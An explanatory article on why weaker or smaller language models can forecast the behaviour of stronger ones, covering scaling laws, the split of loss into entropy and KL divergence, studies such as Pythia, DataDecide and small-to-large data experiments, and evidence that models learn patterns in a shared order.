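# Why weaker neural networks can forecast the behaviour of stronger ones

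## What it means for a weak model to forecast a strong one

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given what came before. The behaviour of small language models often indicates what much larger ones will do. In 2026 the Marin team, which develops language models in the open, released a family of models called Delphi and used the small ones to forecast the final loss (average prediction error) of the largest. The team put its forecast on record beforehand. According to the model card of Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, one member of the family, the forecast came within 0.2% of the result. The forecast took 300 times less computation than training the largest model.

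That forecast was for a single average over a large body of text. It gave no information about which questions the large model would answer correctly, or whether a second large model trained from a different random starting point would answer the same ones correctly. Each of those predictions needs its own evidence.

Developers care about the answers because they spend most of their research computing budget on something other than training the final product. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to synthetic data, unreleased models and experiments at various scales, and a small experiment is worth its cost only if its result holds at the larger scale.

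Safety researchers depend on the same assumption. *Position* (2025) argues that safety findings carry over from small models to large ones, and that frontier laboratories should therefore have to release small "analog" versions of their models. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* predicts that when AI systems do much of the research themselves, they will shrink experiments to save computation, so a large share of future safety work may run on models about as capable as today's. If findings from small models do not carry over, much of that work will not apply to the stronger models it is meant for.

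### Models, training and compute

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each position in a text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Some researchers leave out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers and back. This makes a large difference for small models, since one described as having 70 million parameters may have only 19 million outside the embeddings.

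Training begins with random parameters. At each step, the training program feeds the model a batch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the actual next tokens, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make those tokens more probable. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the text. Two runs with the same code, data and settings but different seeds produce different networks.

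Training compute is the total arithmetic that a run requires. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the standard estimate. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

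compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest Delphi model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens, so its training took an estimated 9 × 10²² operations, close to the 10²³ that Marin lists. The estimate ignores the work that grows with the length of the passage, which is a small share of the total in large models.

The weak model forecasts the behaviour of the strong one. It is weaker either because it is smaller or because its training stopped earlier.

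### Loss, entropy and KL divergence

A model's loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss is 0.69 nats if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 nats if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. Training lowers the average loss over many tokens.

No model can push it to zero, because a writer could continue most sentences in more than one way. Write p(w) for the probability that a human text continues with token w after a given context, and q(w) for the model's probability. The expected loss is the average of ln 1/q(w), weighted by how often each token really occurs. Since 1/q is the product of 1/p and p/q, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, the expected loss splits into two parts:

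Σ p(w) ln 1/q(w) = Σ p(w) ln 1/p(w) + Σ p(w) ln p(w)/q(w)

The term Σ p(w) ln 1/p(w) on the right is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The remaining term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the text's distribution to the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So loss equals entropy plus KL divergence. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the same equation, averaged over contexts, as an exact identity for any model. The KL term is the excess loss, the only part of the loss that a better model can remove.

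Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, illustrate the split between entropy and excess loss with a well-known sentence about city councilmen who refused demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Asked who feared violence, any human reader answers "the councilmen", so the entropy is zero. A model that gives equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of 0.69 nats, all of it excess. On a transcript of fair coin tosses, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.69 nats per toss, all of it entropy.

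The loss figure alone therefore cannot distinguish ignorance from honest uncertainty, and Arora and Goyal point out that nobody can compute the excess from the text alone. Researchers estimate it by extrapolation instead. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained models of many sizes on images, video and mathematics problems, and fitted the loss with a constant plus a term that shrinks as models grow. They read the constant as the entropy of the data and the shrinking term as the KL divergence. The reading requires an assumption, namely that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the data's distribution exactly. For language, their evidence in 2020 was too thin to locate the floor. The fit that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, alongside their Chinchilla model, puts it at 1.69 nats per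 token:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / parameters^0.34 + 410.7 / tokens^0.28

By this formula, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens has a loss of 2.58, of which 0.89 is excess. Making both the model and its data a hundred times larger lowers the loss by about a quarter, to 1.91, and the excess by three quarters, to 0.22. The floor also makes forecasts look more precise, because an error of 0.2% on a loss of 1.91 is 1.7% of the excess. That is still a good forecast, but its error is more than eight times larger when measured against the excess.

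### Three kinds of forecast

The Delphi forecast extended a curve of average loss. To make this kind of forecast, researchers train a series of small models, fit a formula (a scaling law) to their losses, and use it to predict the loss of a larger model, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The method works only if the small models are well tuned for their size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters while varying how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. No law was visible when they tried 4 combinations, but the fit was accurate when they tried 256.

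Scores on tests of ability scale less regularly than loss. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of such tasks scale reliably. This is partly because a test score can hide gradual improvement. In the Delphi family, scores stay near chance below roughly 10²¹ operations, even while the probability the models assign to the right answer rises smoothly.

A developer choosing between two training datasets needs to know which will produce the better large model, but hardly needs that model's exact score. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether small experiments can predict this by training models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better at small scale also did better at 1 billion parameters. Ranking datasets using models with 150 million parameters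 identified the winner in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the eight curve-fitting methods they tried predicted the winner more accurately for the same compute.

A forecast can predict scores closely and still pick the wrong dataset. Suppose two datasets will score 50 and 51 at full scale. A forecast of 51 and 50 is off by only one point each time but picks the wrong dataset, while a forecast of 40 and 41 is off by ten points each time but picks the right one. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats decision accuracy and the error of a scaling-law forecast as separate measures. Rankings can also be unreliable. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* reports that minor changes to the settings of the small runs can reverse which dataset ranks higher. Reliability also depends on the task. Magnusson and colleagues could rank datasets with little compute for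 some tests of school science, but a test of social reasoning remained hard to predict at every size.

The most demanding forecasts are about a single item, such as a token, a question or a passage. The forecaster must predict whether the strong model will answer a particular question correctly, or what probability it will give to a particular word. Average performance is little help with this. Two models that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly may have all 60 correct answers in common, or as few as 20. Predicting whether a large model will fail in a particular dangerous situation therefore requires an item-level forecast, which a well-fitted loss curve does not provide.

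### Four kinds of convergence

Several of the proposed explanations include the claim that models "converge", meaning that they grow more alike. This claim has no definite meaning unless we specify which models are being compared and how their similarity is measured.

Convergence across training time means that a model's predictions change less and less between checkpoints as a training run goes on. Convergence across seeds is between separate runs of the same design on the same data. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models* (2025) measures it by the average KL divergence between the predictions of such runs, where a smaller divergence means more convergence. Convergence across sizes is between small and large networks, and convergence across architectures is between networks of different designs. For example, transformers relate each token directly to the earlier ones, while Mamba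 and RWKV carry a running summary of the text forward. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared all three designs, at sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that their behaviour changes in very similar ways over training.

None of these guarantees another. A run can settle firmly on answers that differ from those of a run with another seed. Two sizes can pass through the same stages and still differ on individual words. Even models with equal loss can disagree. Suppose a text continues with "yes" or "no" equally often. Model A says "yes" with probability 0.8, and model B says "yes" with probability 0.2. Both have a loss of 0.92 nats and a KL divergence of 0.22 from the text, but the divergence between the two models is 0.83, nearly four times as large. Equal loss ensures that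 predictions match only when the excess loss is close to zero.

### Pythia and PolyPythias

To study such questions, researchers need models that differ in one respect at a time and whose training histories are preserved. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public family of models for this purpose, in eight sizes: 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. They trained each of the 16 models on about 300 billion tokens and, within each version of the data, gave every size the same text in the same order.

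The team saved 154 checkpoints of every model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every thousand steps up to step 143,000. Excluding embeddings, the 12-billion-parameter model has about 600 times as many parameters as the 70-million-parameter model, so it uses as much compute in its first 240 steps as the small model does in its whole training. Comparing them at equal compute therefore requires checkpoints from the very beginning of the large model's training.

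An early study, Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training*, used the checkpoints to track the networks' internals. In every size it examined, the distribution of certain attention weights changed shape rather suddenly at around step 20,000. This similarity in weight statistics does not show that networks of different sizes behave similarly.

The original Pythia had one run per size and dataset, so it could not show how much of a model's behaviour was due to chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs on the standard Pile, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). This brings the total to ten runs per size and adds about 7,000 checkpoints. A new seed changes the starting parameters. It also changes what each batch contains, because the software shuffles documents before cutting them into training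 passages. The repeated runs showed that overall accuracy barely depends on the seed, but that runs with different seeds agree only moderately on individual questions.

### The competing explanations

Five explanations could account for the similarity between weak and strong models. They could all be true, but they imply different results when the training data, random seed or training method changes.

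- The data set a shared target: models trained on the same text approach the same distribution, and so approach one another.
- Models learn in a shared order, with frequent and simple patterns before rare and complex ones, so a weak model resembles an earlier stage of a strong one.
- Networks have a shared scaling limit: as they grow, their training approaches a common course, which small networks already follow roughly.
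- Networks form shared internal representations of the world, whatever their design, and similar behaviour follows from these.
- Model makers use shared ingredients, including the same web text, similar designs and one another's outputs, so that much of the likeness comes from the industry's habits.

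## The view that the training data decide the outcome

The simplest explanation for the likeness between models is that they all imitate the same data. James Betker, who had spent almost a year training generative models at OpenAI, argued in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023) that nearly every model with enough parameters and training time "converges to the same point" when trained on the same dataset. His examples were image generators. Large diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, produced the same images whether they used convolutional networks or transformers, and models that generate an image piece by piece produced the same images as diffusion models. Betker concluded that the dataset alone determines a model's behaviour, and that architecture, optimizer and training settings affect only how efficiently the model uses computation to approximate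 that dataset. On this view, a name like ChatGPT or Claude refers to a dataset rather than a set of weights.

The post contains no measurements, so it is hard to know how similar the images were. It claims only that large, thoroughly trained models converge across architectures. Michaelov and colleagues' comparison of three language model designs fits this claim, but the better argument for it is mathematical.

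### Why accurate models must agree

Write p for the true distribution of the next token and q for a model's prediction. The total variation distance between them is half the sum, over all tokens, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. It runs from 0 to 1, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of tokens. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this distance in terms of the KL divergence:

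distance(p, q) ≤ √(KL / 2)

The KL divergence, averaged over contexts, is the model's excess loss, e. The square root is concave, so the average distance over contexts is at most √(e/2).

Now take two models with excess losses e₁ and e₂. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from one model to the other is no greater than the distance from the first model to the truth plus the distance from the truth to the second:

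gap between the models ≤ √(e₁/2) + √(e₂/2)

If both excess losses are 0.02 nats, each model is within 0.1 of the true distribution, and the two models are within 0.2 of each other. The derivation does not depend on architecture, optimizer or seed, so any two very good models of the same text must make similar predictions.

The guarantee weakens quickly as models get worse. If two models each have an excess loss of 0.5 nats, each may be 0.5 away from the true distribution, so the bound on the gap between them is 1. This gives no information, because no two distributions can differ by more than 1. The bound is also weak at realistic losses. The Chinchilla formula gave excess losses of 0.89 nats for a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.22 nats for a much larger one. The bound is about two thirds for two models of the larger kind, and just under 1 for one of each.

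Real models may agree far better than this, but two models can differ by nearly as much as the bound allows. The two models that gave "yes" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 when the text was evenly split each have an excess loss of 0.22. Their predictions differ by 0.6, and the bound for that loss is two thirds.

The argument therefore explains why strong models agree with each other, but not why weak models can forecast their behaviour. If the strong model were perfect, the weak model's errors about the strong model would be the same as its errors about the text. A theory of forecasting has to explain why a model with large errors is still informative.

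The bound is also an average over text like the training data, so it guarantees nothing about any single item. An average excess of 0.02 nats could mean perfect prediction in 999 contexts out of a thousand and an excess of 20 nats in the remaining one.

### Agreement between inaccurate models

*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which two models must agree even if both are far from the truth. The basic case is a model that predicts a number, with a penalty equal to the square of its error.

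For a single example, let r₁ and r₂ be the two models' errors (prediction minus true value). The difference between the predictions is r₁ − r₂, because the true value cancels. A third model that averaged the two predictions would have an error of (r₁ + r₂)/2. Multiplying out the squares gives:

(r₁ − r₂)² = 2r₁² + 2r₂² − (r₁ + r₂)²

The last term is four times the squared error of the averaged model. Taking the mean over all examples, and writing L₁, L₂ and L for the mean squared errors of the two models and of their average:

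expected squared disagreement = 2(L₁ + L₂ − 2L)

If both models have a loss of 0.30 and their average has a loss of 0.29, the disagreement is 2 × (0.60 − 0.58) = 0.04, which corresponds to a typical difference of 0.2 between predictions. If averaging had cut the loss to 0.20, the disagreement would have been 0.40. Models that disagree widely make different errors, and averaging cancels some of them, so if averaging barely reduces the loss, the models cannot have disagreed much.

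Nobody has to build the averaged model, because it is possible to limit how good it could be. Place two networks of n internal units side by side and average their outputs, and the result is a single network of 2n units. The average therefore cannot beat the best possible network of that size. Let R(n) be the lowest loss that any network of n units can reach, and suppose that both models come within ε of it. Then:

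expected squared disagreement ≤ 4(R(n) − R(2n) + ε)

With R(n) = 0.30, R(2n) = 0.29 and ε = 0, the bound is again 0.04. It depends on how much the loss would fall if the network doubled in size, not on how high the loss is, so two networks that perform equally badly on a task must still agree closely if doubling their units would barely reduce the loss.

Such flat stretches must exist. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, at most ten doublings of the network's size can each lower it by 0.1 or more, so the curve must have a flatter step by the time the network has about a thousand units. Where loss follows a power law in size, as scaling laws describe, the bound on disagreement shrinks with the same exponent.

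Eaton and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. For regression trees, depth takes the place of network size. Stacking combines k separately trained models by linear regression. Its expected disagreement is at most four times the improvement from using 2k models, and they show that the factor of four cannot be lowered in general. For gradient boosting, which adds simple models one after another, disagreement falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds.

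The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Each network must come close to the best of all networks of its size, whatever their wiring, and ordinary training does not guarantee this. Both models must learn from the same distribution. The loss must be squared error or another "strongly convex" loss, meaning one that curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. A language model's loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that occurred, so it is flat in the directions that shift probability among the other tokens, and the theorem does not cover it directly. Eaton and colleagues suggest by analogy, without proof, that their result may help explain the high agreement that other researchers measured among 50 large language models.

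The identity also applies to a weak and a strong model. If averaging the two does no better than the strong model alone, their disagreement is at most twice the difference in their losses. With losses of 0.40 and 0.30, this limit is 0.20, which allows a typical difference of up to 0.45 between predictions. For values that range from 0 to 1, this is too loose to explain most of the observed similarity.

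### How a change of data moves small and large models

A small model can be worse than a large one at everything and still improve or deteriorate as the large one would when the training data change, so it can forecast the large model's behaviour without agreeing with it. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tested this version of the data view directly.

The researchers trained models on ten different distributions of text. Six came from single sources: a broad web mixture, arXiv papers, books, Wikipedia, Semantic Scholar articles and Markdown files. The other four were the output of selection algorithms, including one that picked the documents expected to help most on certain tests and a reversed version that picked those expected to harm most. The models had between 40 and 760 million parameters and were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers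 measured each model's loss on six test sets: two collections of general text (C4 and the Pile), reading comprehension (SQuAD), trivia (TriviaQA), predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag). For each test set, they then checked whether the training distributions that gave a small model a low loss also gave the 760-million-parameter model a low loss.

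Losses of the 57-million-parameter models generally correlated strongly with those of the largest models, although training them took 175 times less compute. An appendix lists the small models in this comparison as having 80 million parameters and using 85 times less compute, so the exact gap is unclear. The correlation was generally higher for models closer in size to the largest. For 40-million-parameter models, which used 370 times less compute, it remained high on four of the six test sets but was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

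On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, some small models were no more accurate than guessing, yet their losses still tracked those of the large model. The Delphi results make this less surprising, since those models also gave the right answers more probability while their scores stayed near chance.

Khaddaj and colleagues also compared the small and large models' losses on individual test items across the ten training distributions. The two models' losses moved together on the great majority of HellaSwag items, but less closely on SQuAD. A small model's loss on a question could rise and fall exactly with the large model's as the training data change, without indicating whether the large model gets the question right.

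A smaller experiment with image classifiers had the same result. The team chose four test images at random and removed various parts of the training set, such as the images most similar to the test image or up to three quarters of its class. The confidence of a narrow network and of one eight times wider rose and fell together.

The similarity between small and large networks begins to fail in two practical uses. The first is data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributes to a particular prediction. Khaddaj and colleagues predicted how a large network's losses would change when it trained on random subsets of ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.21 with estimates from the large network itself and only slightly worse, 0.19, with estimates from networks a thousand times smaller. Both correlations are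 low, which they blame on the estimation methods and the randomness of training.

Small models can also choose documents for a larger language model to train on. Models with at least 125 million parameters selected data that improved the 760-million-parameter model much more than randomly selected data did, on both SQuAD and LAMBADA. But the benefit began to shrink once the small model took only about a quarter as much compute to train as the large one. Choosing individual documents is evidently harder for a small model than ranking ten very different sources.

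That contrast between sources also limits what the main result can show, because it makes strong correlations fairly easy to obtain. A model trained on Markdown files, for example, will be poor at continuing everyday stories at any size. All the language models also shared one basic design, so the experiment supports the claim that data have similar effects at different sizes, but not Betker's claim that architecture is irrelevant.

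### Choosing training data with small models

Developers usually face a harder choice, between datasets that are all reasonable. The 25 datasets in DataDecide include many similar ones, such as versions of one web collection with different strengths of quality filter. Even so, results from small models correctly predicted which dataset would be better for the 1-billion-parameter target about 80% of the time.

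Magnusson and colleagues found that this accuracy rises steadily as the compute spent on the small models is multiplied. Whether the compute goes into a finished small model or an unfinished larger one makes little difference, but the choice of test matters much more. Questions from an easy school science test separated good datasets from bad ones with 100,000 times less compute than the target model needs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, rankings were hardly better than guesses until the forecasts came from partly trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter target models.

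A test is useful for ranking datasets when scores differ much more between datasets than between seeds. Even at 1 billion parameters, runs with different seeds on some datasets had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tests, which is enough to reverse the order of two datasets with similar scores.

One remedy is to record the probability that a small model gives to the correct answer instead of whether it answers correctly. On two programming tests, this change raised the accuracy of dataset choices from about the level of guessing to 80%. On several well-known tests, researchers could use these probabilities to make more than 80% of choices correctly with small models that used 0.01% of the target's compute. The change did not help on two mathematics tests, and probability stopped being the better measure when the small models came within a factor of ten of the target's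 compute.

Other researchers have used the same 25 datasets to look for better signals. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) introduced a score called rBridge, which ranks the datasets by how well models trained on them reason. It used models with fewer than 100 million parameters to forecast the performance of one with 1.2 billion. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tries to rank the datasets without running the small models on the final tests, because models of that size often score at chance and loss on general text predicts test scores poorly.

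A more basic criticism, made in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, is that comparisons like DataDecide do not tune the training settings separately for each dataset. A development team would tune them for whichever dataset it chose. In one example, a 125-million-parameter model did better when trained on a standard web dataset than on a more strictly deduplicated version, but a slight increase in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, reversed the result.

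The reason is visible in a single training step. For a learning rate η, the change in test loss is approximately:

−η × (alignment) + η² × (curvature)

Alignment measures how far a step that suits the training batch also suits the test data. The curvature term measures how much that step overshoots. Suppose dataset A has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature of 40, while B has 0.8 and 10. With a learning rate of 0.001, A lowers the loss more. At 0.01, B lowers it more, because raising the learning rate tenfold multiplies the alignment term by ten but the curvature term by a hundred.

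The team proposes training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The models learn less, but their ranking of the datasets then depends mainly on alignment. The team compared 23 datasets in more than 20,000 training runs, tuning the large models separately for each dataset. The rank correlation between small and large models rose from below 0.75 at the usual learning rates to above 0.92 at low ones. The team also proved, for a simplified type of network in which only the last layer is trained, that a wide enough network with a low enough learning rate will probably rank two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide one.

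These results only partly support the data view. The low learning rate works because it isolates something close to a property of the data, how well the training text matches the test text, and that property carries over between model sizes. But if a small adjustment to the learning rate can change which dataset is better, the data alone don't determine a model's behaviour, at least at the sizes where developers run their experiments.

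### When larger models reverse the ranking

Some reversals occur because the dataset that is better for a small model is worse for a large one. Noise and poor settings do not cause these reversals, so no improvement to the small experiment will remove them.

Developers routinely filter web text before training models on it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with five filtered versions of that sample, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. For a model with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions gave better results than the raw text, and training on up to 100 billion tokens (many passes over the same sample) showed no sign that this would change. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw text eventually gave better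 results than every filtered version, and it did so earlier in training for larger models.

Documents with their words shuffled into random order had a similar effect. Adding them harmed the 15-million-parameter model, but a 330-million-parameter model trained for long enough gained from most such additions, presumably because a scrambled sentence about France and Paris still links the two words. So the value of a document depends on the size of the model that trains on it. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a whole 240-trillion-token web collection, raw text could overtake text selected by one standard filter at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about ten million times the compute of the largest Delphi model, so filtering remains sensible for now.

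Repeating scarce text produces the same kind of reversal at much smaller scales. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed 100 million tokens of specialised text with general web text and varied the number of passes over the specialised part. On a collection of mathematical and scientific writing, 16 passes worked better than 8 for a model with 50 million parameters. At 80 million parameters, 8 passes were better by 0.10 nats. At 520 million, they were better by 0.52 nats with half the training compute, and a repeat with new seeds gave nearly the same margin. More training helps every model, but repeating the same text also does harm, and the harm grows faster with model size than the benefit does.

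Both studies are consistent with Betker's claim, which covers only models with "enough weights", but they make it harder to use that claim to explain forecasting. A 15-million-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter model can train on the same text and support opposite conclusions about it, because the smaller one cannot learn all of it. To predict which conclusions will hold for the larger model, we need to know what a limited model does and does not learn from its data, and the data alone do not determine that.

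Both studies also involve many passes over the same text. Evidence supports the low-learning-rate remedy only for a single pass, so it may not help here.

Training at several small sizes and looking for a trend does help. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares datasets quickly at one size, then fits scaling laws to check that the ranking holds as models grow. Curve fitting brought no gain in DataDecide, but a ranking from a single size cannot predict that one dataset will overtake another at a larger size. Magnusson and colleagues frequently saw the trends for different datasets cross, although they could not easily tell real crossings from noise.

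Wang and Kanamori point out that measuring the small model more precisely gives a better estimate of one option's current lead over another, but not of how fast that lead is shrinking. They therefore trained models at 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, extrapolated each option's distance from the best one, and kept a shortlist of three repetition counts instead of picking one. On medical and legal text, the shortlist contained the best of the seven original options at both 200 and 520 million parameters. At 520 million, the best shortlisted option beat the one that had performed best at 80 million by 0.85 nats on the medical text and 2.49 on the legal text. Running only the shortlisted options at 520 million parameters would have taken about a third of the compute needed to try all seven, including the small runs.

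## The view that models learn the same things in the same order

A limited model cannot learn everything in its training data, so what it knows depends on what it learns first. If all models learn in the same order, a strong model has learned whatever a weak model has, and more. This would explain how a weak model can be informative about a strong one despite making large errors.

Even if models learn the same things in the same order, a weak model can forecast a strong one only if the strong model keeps what it learned early on. If later training overwrites that early learning, the weak model's behaviour indicates how the strong model used to behave, which may differ from how it behaves now.

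### The order in which image classifiers learn

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, looked for a common order by training many copies of the same network. In their main experiment they trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, each with its own seed. For every image, at many points in training, the team computed:

agreement = copies that classify the image correctly / all copies

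An image's accessibility score is the average of this score over all of training, and it is high if most copies learn the image early. The team also recorded the largest share of copies that gave an image the same label, right or wrong.

Suppose each of the 27 copies is right about half of the images. If the copies learned independently, about half of them would be right about any given image, and a histogram of the fraction of copies that are right about each image would have one peak, at 0.5. The chance that all 27 were right about a given image would be 1 in 134 million. If the copies learned in exactly the same order, they would all be right about the same half of the images, and the histogram would have two peaks, at 0 and 1.

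The real histogram had two peaks. After a few passes through the data, nearly all copies were wrong about most images and nearly all were right about a small group. As training continued, images moved from the peak at 0 to the peak at 1, with few in between at any time. The copies also tended to give the same wrong labels. Once a copy had learned an image, it rarely got that image wrong later.

Networks of different designs learned in a similar order. The accessibility scores of two separate groups of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, which has similar accuracy, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older network that makes nearly twice as many errors.

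Hacohen and colleagues also compared the majority vote of the ResNet-50 networks with that of the AlexNet networks when the two votes were equally accurate. The two votes were right about largely the same images. After AlexNet stopped improving, ResNet-50 learned the remaining images that AlexNet had learned, and then learned images that AlexNet had not. The team found the same relation between ordinary networks and simplified networks that used only linear operations.

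Majority votes hide differences between individual networks, so one weak network predicts the behaviour of one strong network less reliably than these comparisons suggest. The PolyPythias runs, which were identical except for their seeds, agreed only moderately on individual questions.

### Where the shared order disappears

The independent baseline is easy to beat. Two peaks would also appear if some images were harder than others for every learning method, and we could then learn nothing about neural networks from the order.

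Hacohen and colleagues tested whether a non-neural method learns images in the same order as neural networks. They used AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by adding simple rules one at a time, and trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. AdaBoost's learning order had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order. When the team gave AdaBoost the internal features of a trained network instead of raw pixels, its accuracy rose sharply but the correlation fell to 0.05. The images can therefore be learned in more than one order, and neural networks share a particular one.

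But neural networks do not learn examples in the same order on every task. The team trained 100 networks on artificial images of striped patches, in 12 overlapping classes that differed in colour and orientation. The histogram had a single peak that moved towards 1, although two peaks partly reappeared on test images at the end of training. Another 100 networks learned to separate points from two heavily overlapping clouds, and each network's progress looked fully independent of the others'. Networks trained on photographs with randomly shuffled labels memorised all the labels, but each in its own order.

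A later study conflicts with the result for shuffled labels. In *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021) trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels. They measured agreement as the number of images that all five networks classified correctly, divided by the number that at least one classified correctly. Agreement was clearly higher than the minimum possible given the networks' accuracy. The two teams used different images, networks and measures, and it is unclear which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

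Networks plausibly follow a common order when some patterns in the data are much easier to find than others. The overlapping clouds have one boundary to find, and no group of points is an obvious place to start. Text, by contrast, has patterns at many levels, from the frequency of single words to the logic of an argument.

### From word frequencies to sentences

An n-gram model predicts the next token from counts of short sequences. A unigram model uses only how common each token is, a bigram model also uses the preceding token, and a 5-gram model uses the preceding four. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared four language models, including ones with an older design called the LSTM, and found that all of them predicted by word frequency alone early in training.

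Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked the later stages. They trained five models with 124 million parameters, each with a different seed and order of text, and compared their predictions for a million tokens with those of n-gram models. Similarity to the unigram model peaked at around step 1,000, followed by similarity to the 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models, in that order. Michaelov and colleagues found the same phases in Mamba and RWKV.

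The models' output shows these stages. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens they produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, most of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000 they generally wrote coherent sentences.

The similarity between runs extends to single tokens. Chang and colleagues plotted the loss on each token over training and compared the curves across runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to those of 99.93% of other tokens. A token's loss also rose and fell suddenly at similar times in different runs. Each run received the text in a different order, so no single batch of text can explain this. Chang and colleagues infer that models can learn some things only after they have learned others.

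Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested whether the early stages depend on a model's size. They generated text from unigram and bigram models and measured the loss on it of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters throughout training. At every size, the loss on unigram text reached its first low point before the loss on bigram text. Both low points came between steps 64 and 256. Changing the seed made very little difference.

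Models of all sizes reach this stage after a similar number of steps, so compute is a poor measure of how far a model has progressed. By step 240, the largest Pythia model has used as much compute as the 70-million-parameter model uses in its whole training, but it is still near the word-pair stage, which the smaller model passed long before its training ended. Comparing models with equal loss is fairer.

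### Models of different sizes at equal loss

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, made this comparison with OPT, a family of models that Meta trained on the same text. They used checkpoints of six models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and matched them by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Whatever their size, models with equal perplexity made similar predictions and had similar average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks. Scores on individual tasks fluctuated much more, but still followed perplexity.

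The team also sorted tokens by whether their perplexity was still falling, rising or settled. Tokens that had settled after a tenth of the 1.3-billion-parameter model's training had also settled in the larger models, but the perplexity of tokens that had settled by the same stage in the 175-billion-parameter model was still falling in smaller ones. The large model's settled tokens therefore roughly included the small model's.

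A common path would produce this result, but the evidence is limited. The settled tokens were mainly prepositions, articles and punctuation, where we would not expect strong and weak models to differ most. About 40% of tokens fitted none of the three categories. A prediction also counts as settled once it stops changing, even if it is a bad one.

Xia and colleagues also found text that small models predict better than large ones. They generated it by subtracting the 30-billion-parameter model's probability for each possible next token from the 125-million-parameter model's, then choosing among the tokens with a positive result. The text was grammatical but odd, as in "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great." Perplexity on this text rose with model size, including among GPT-Neo models, which another developer trained on different data.

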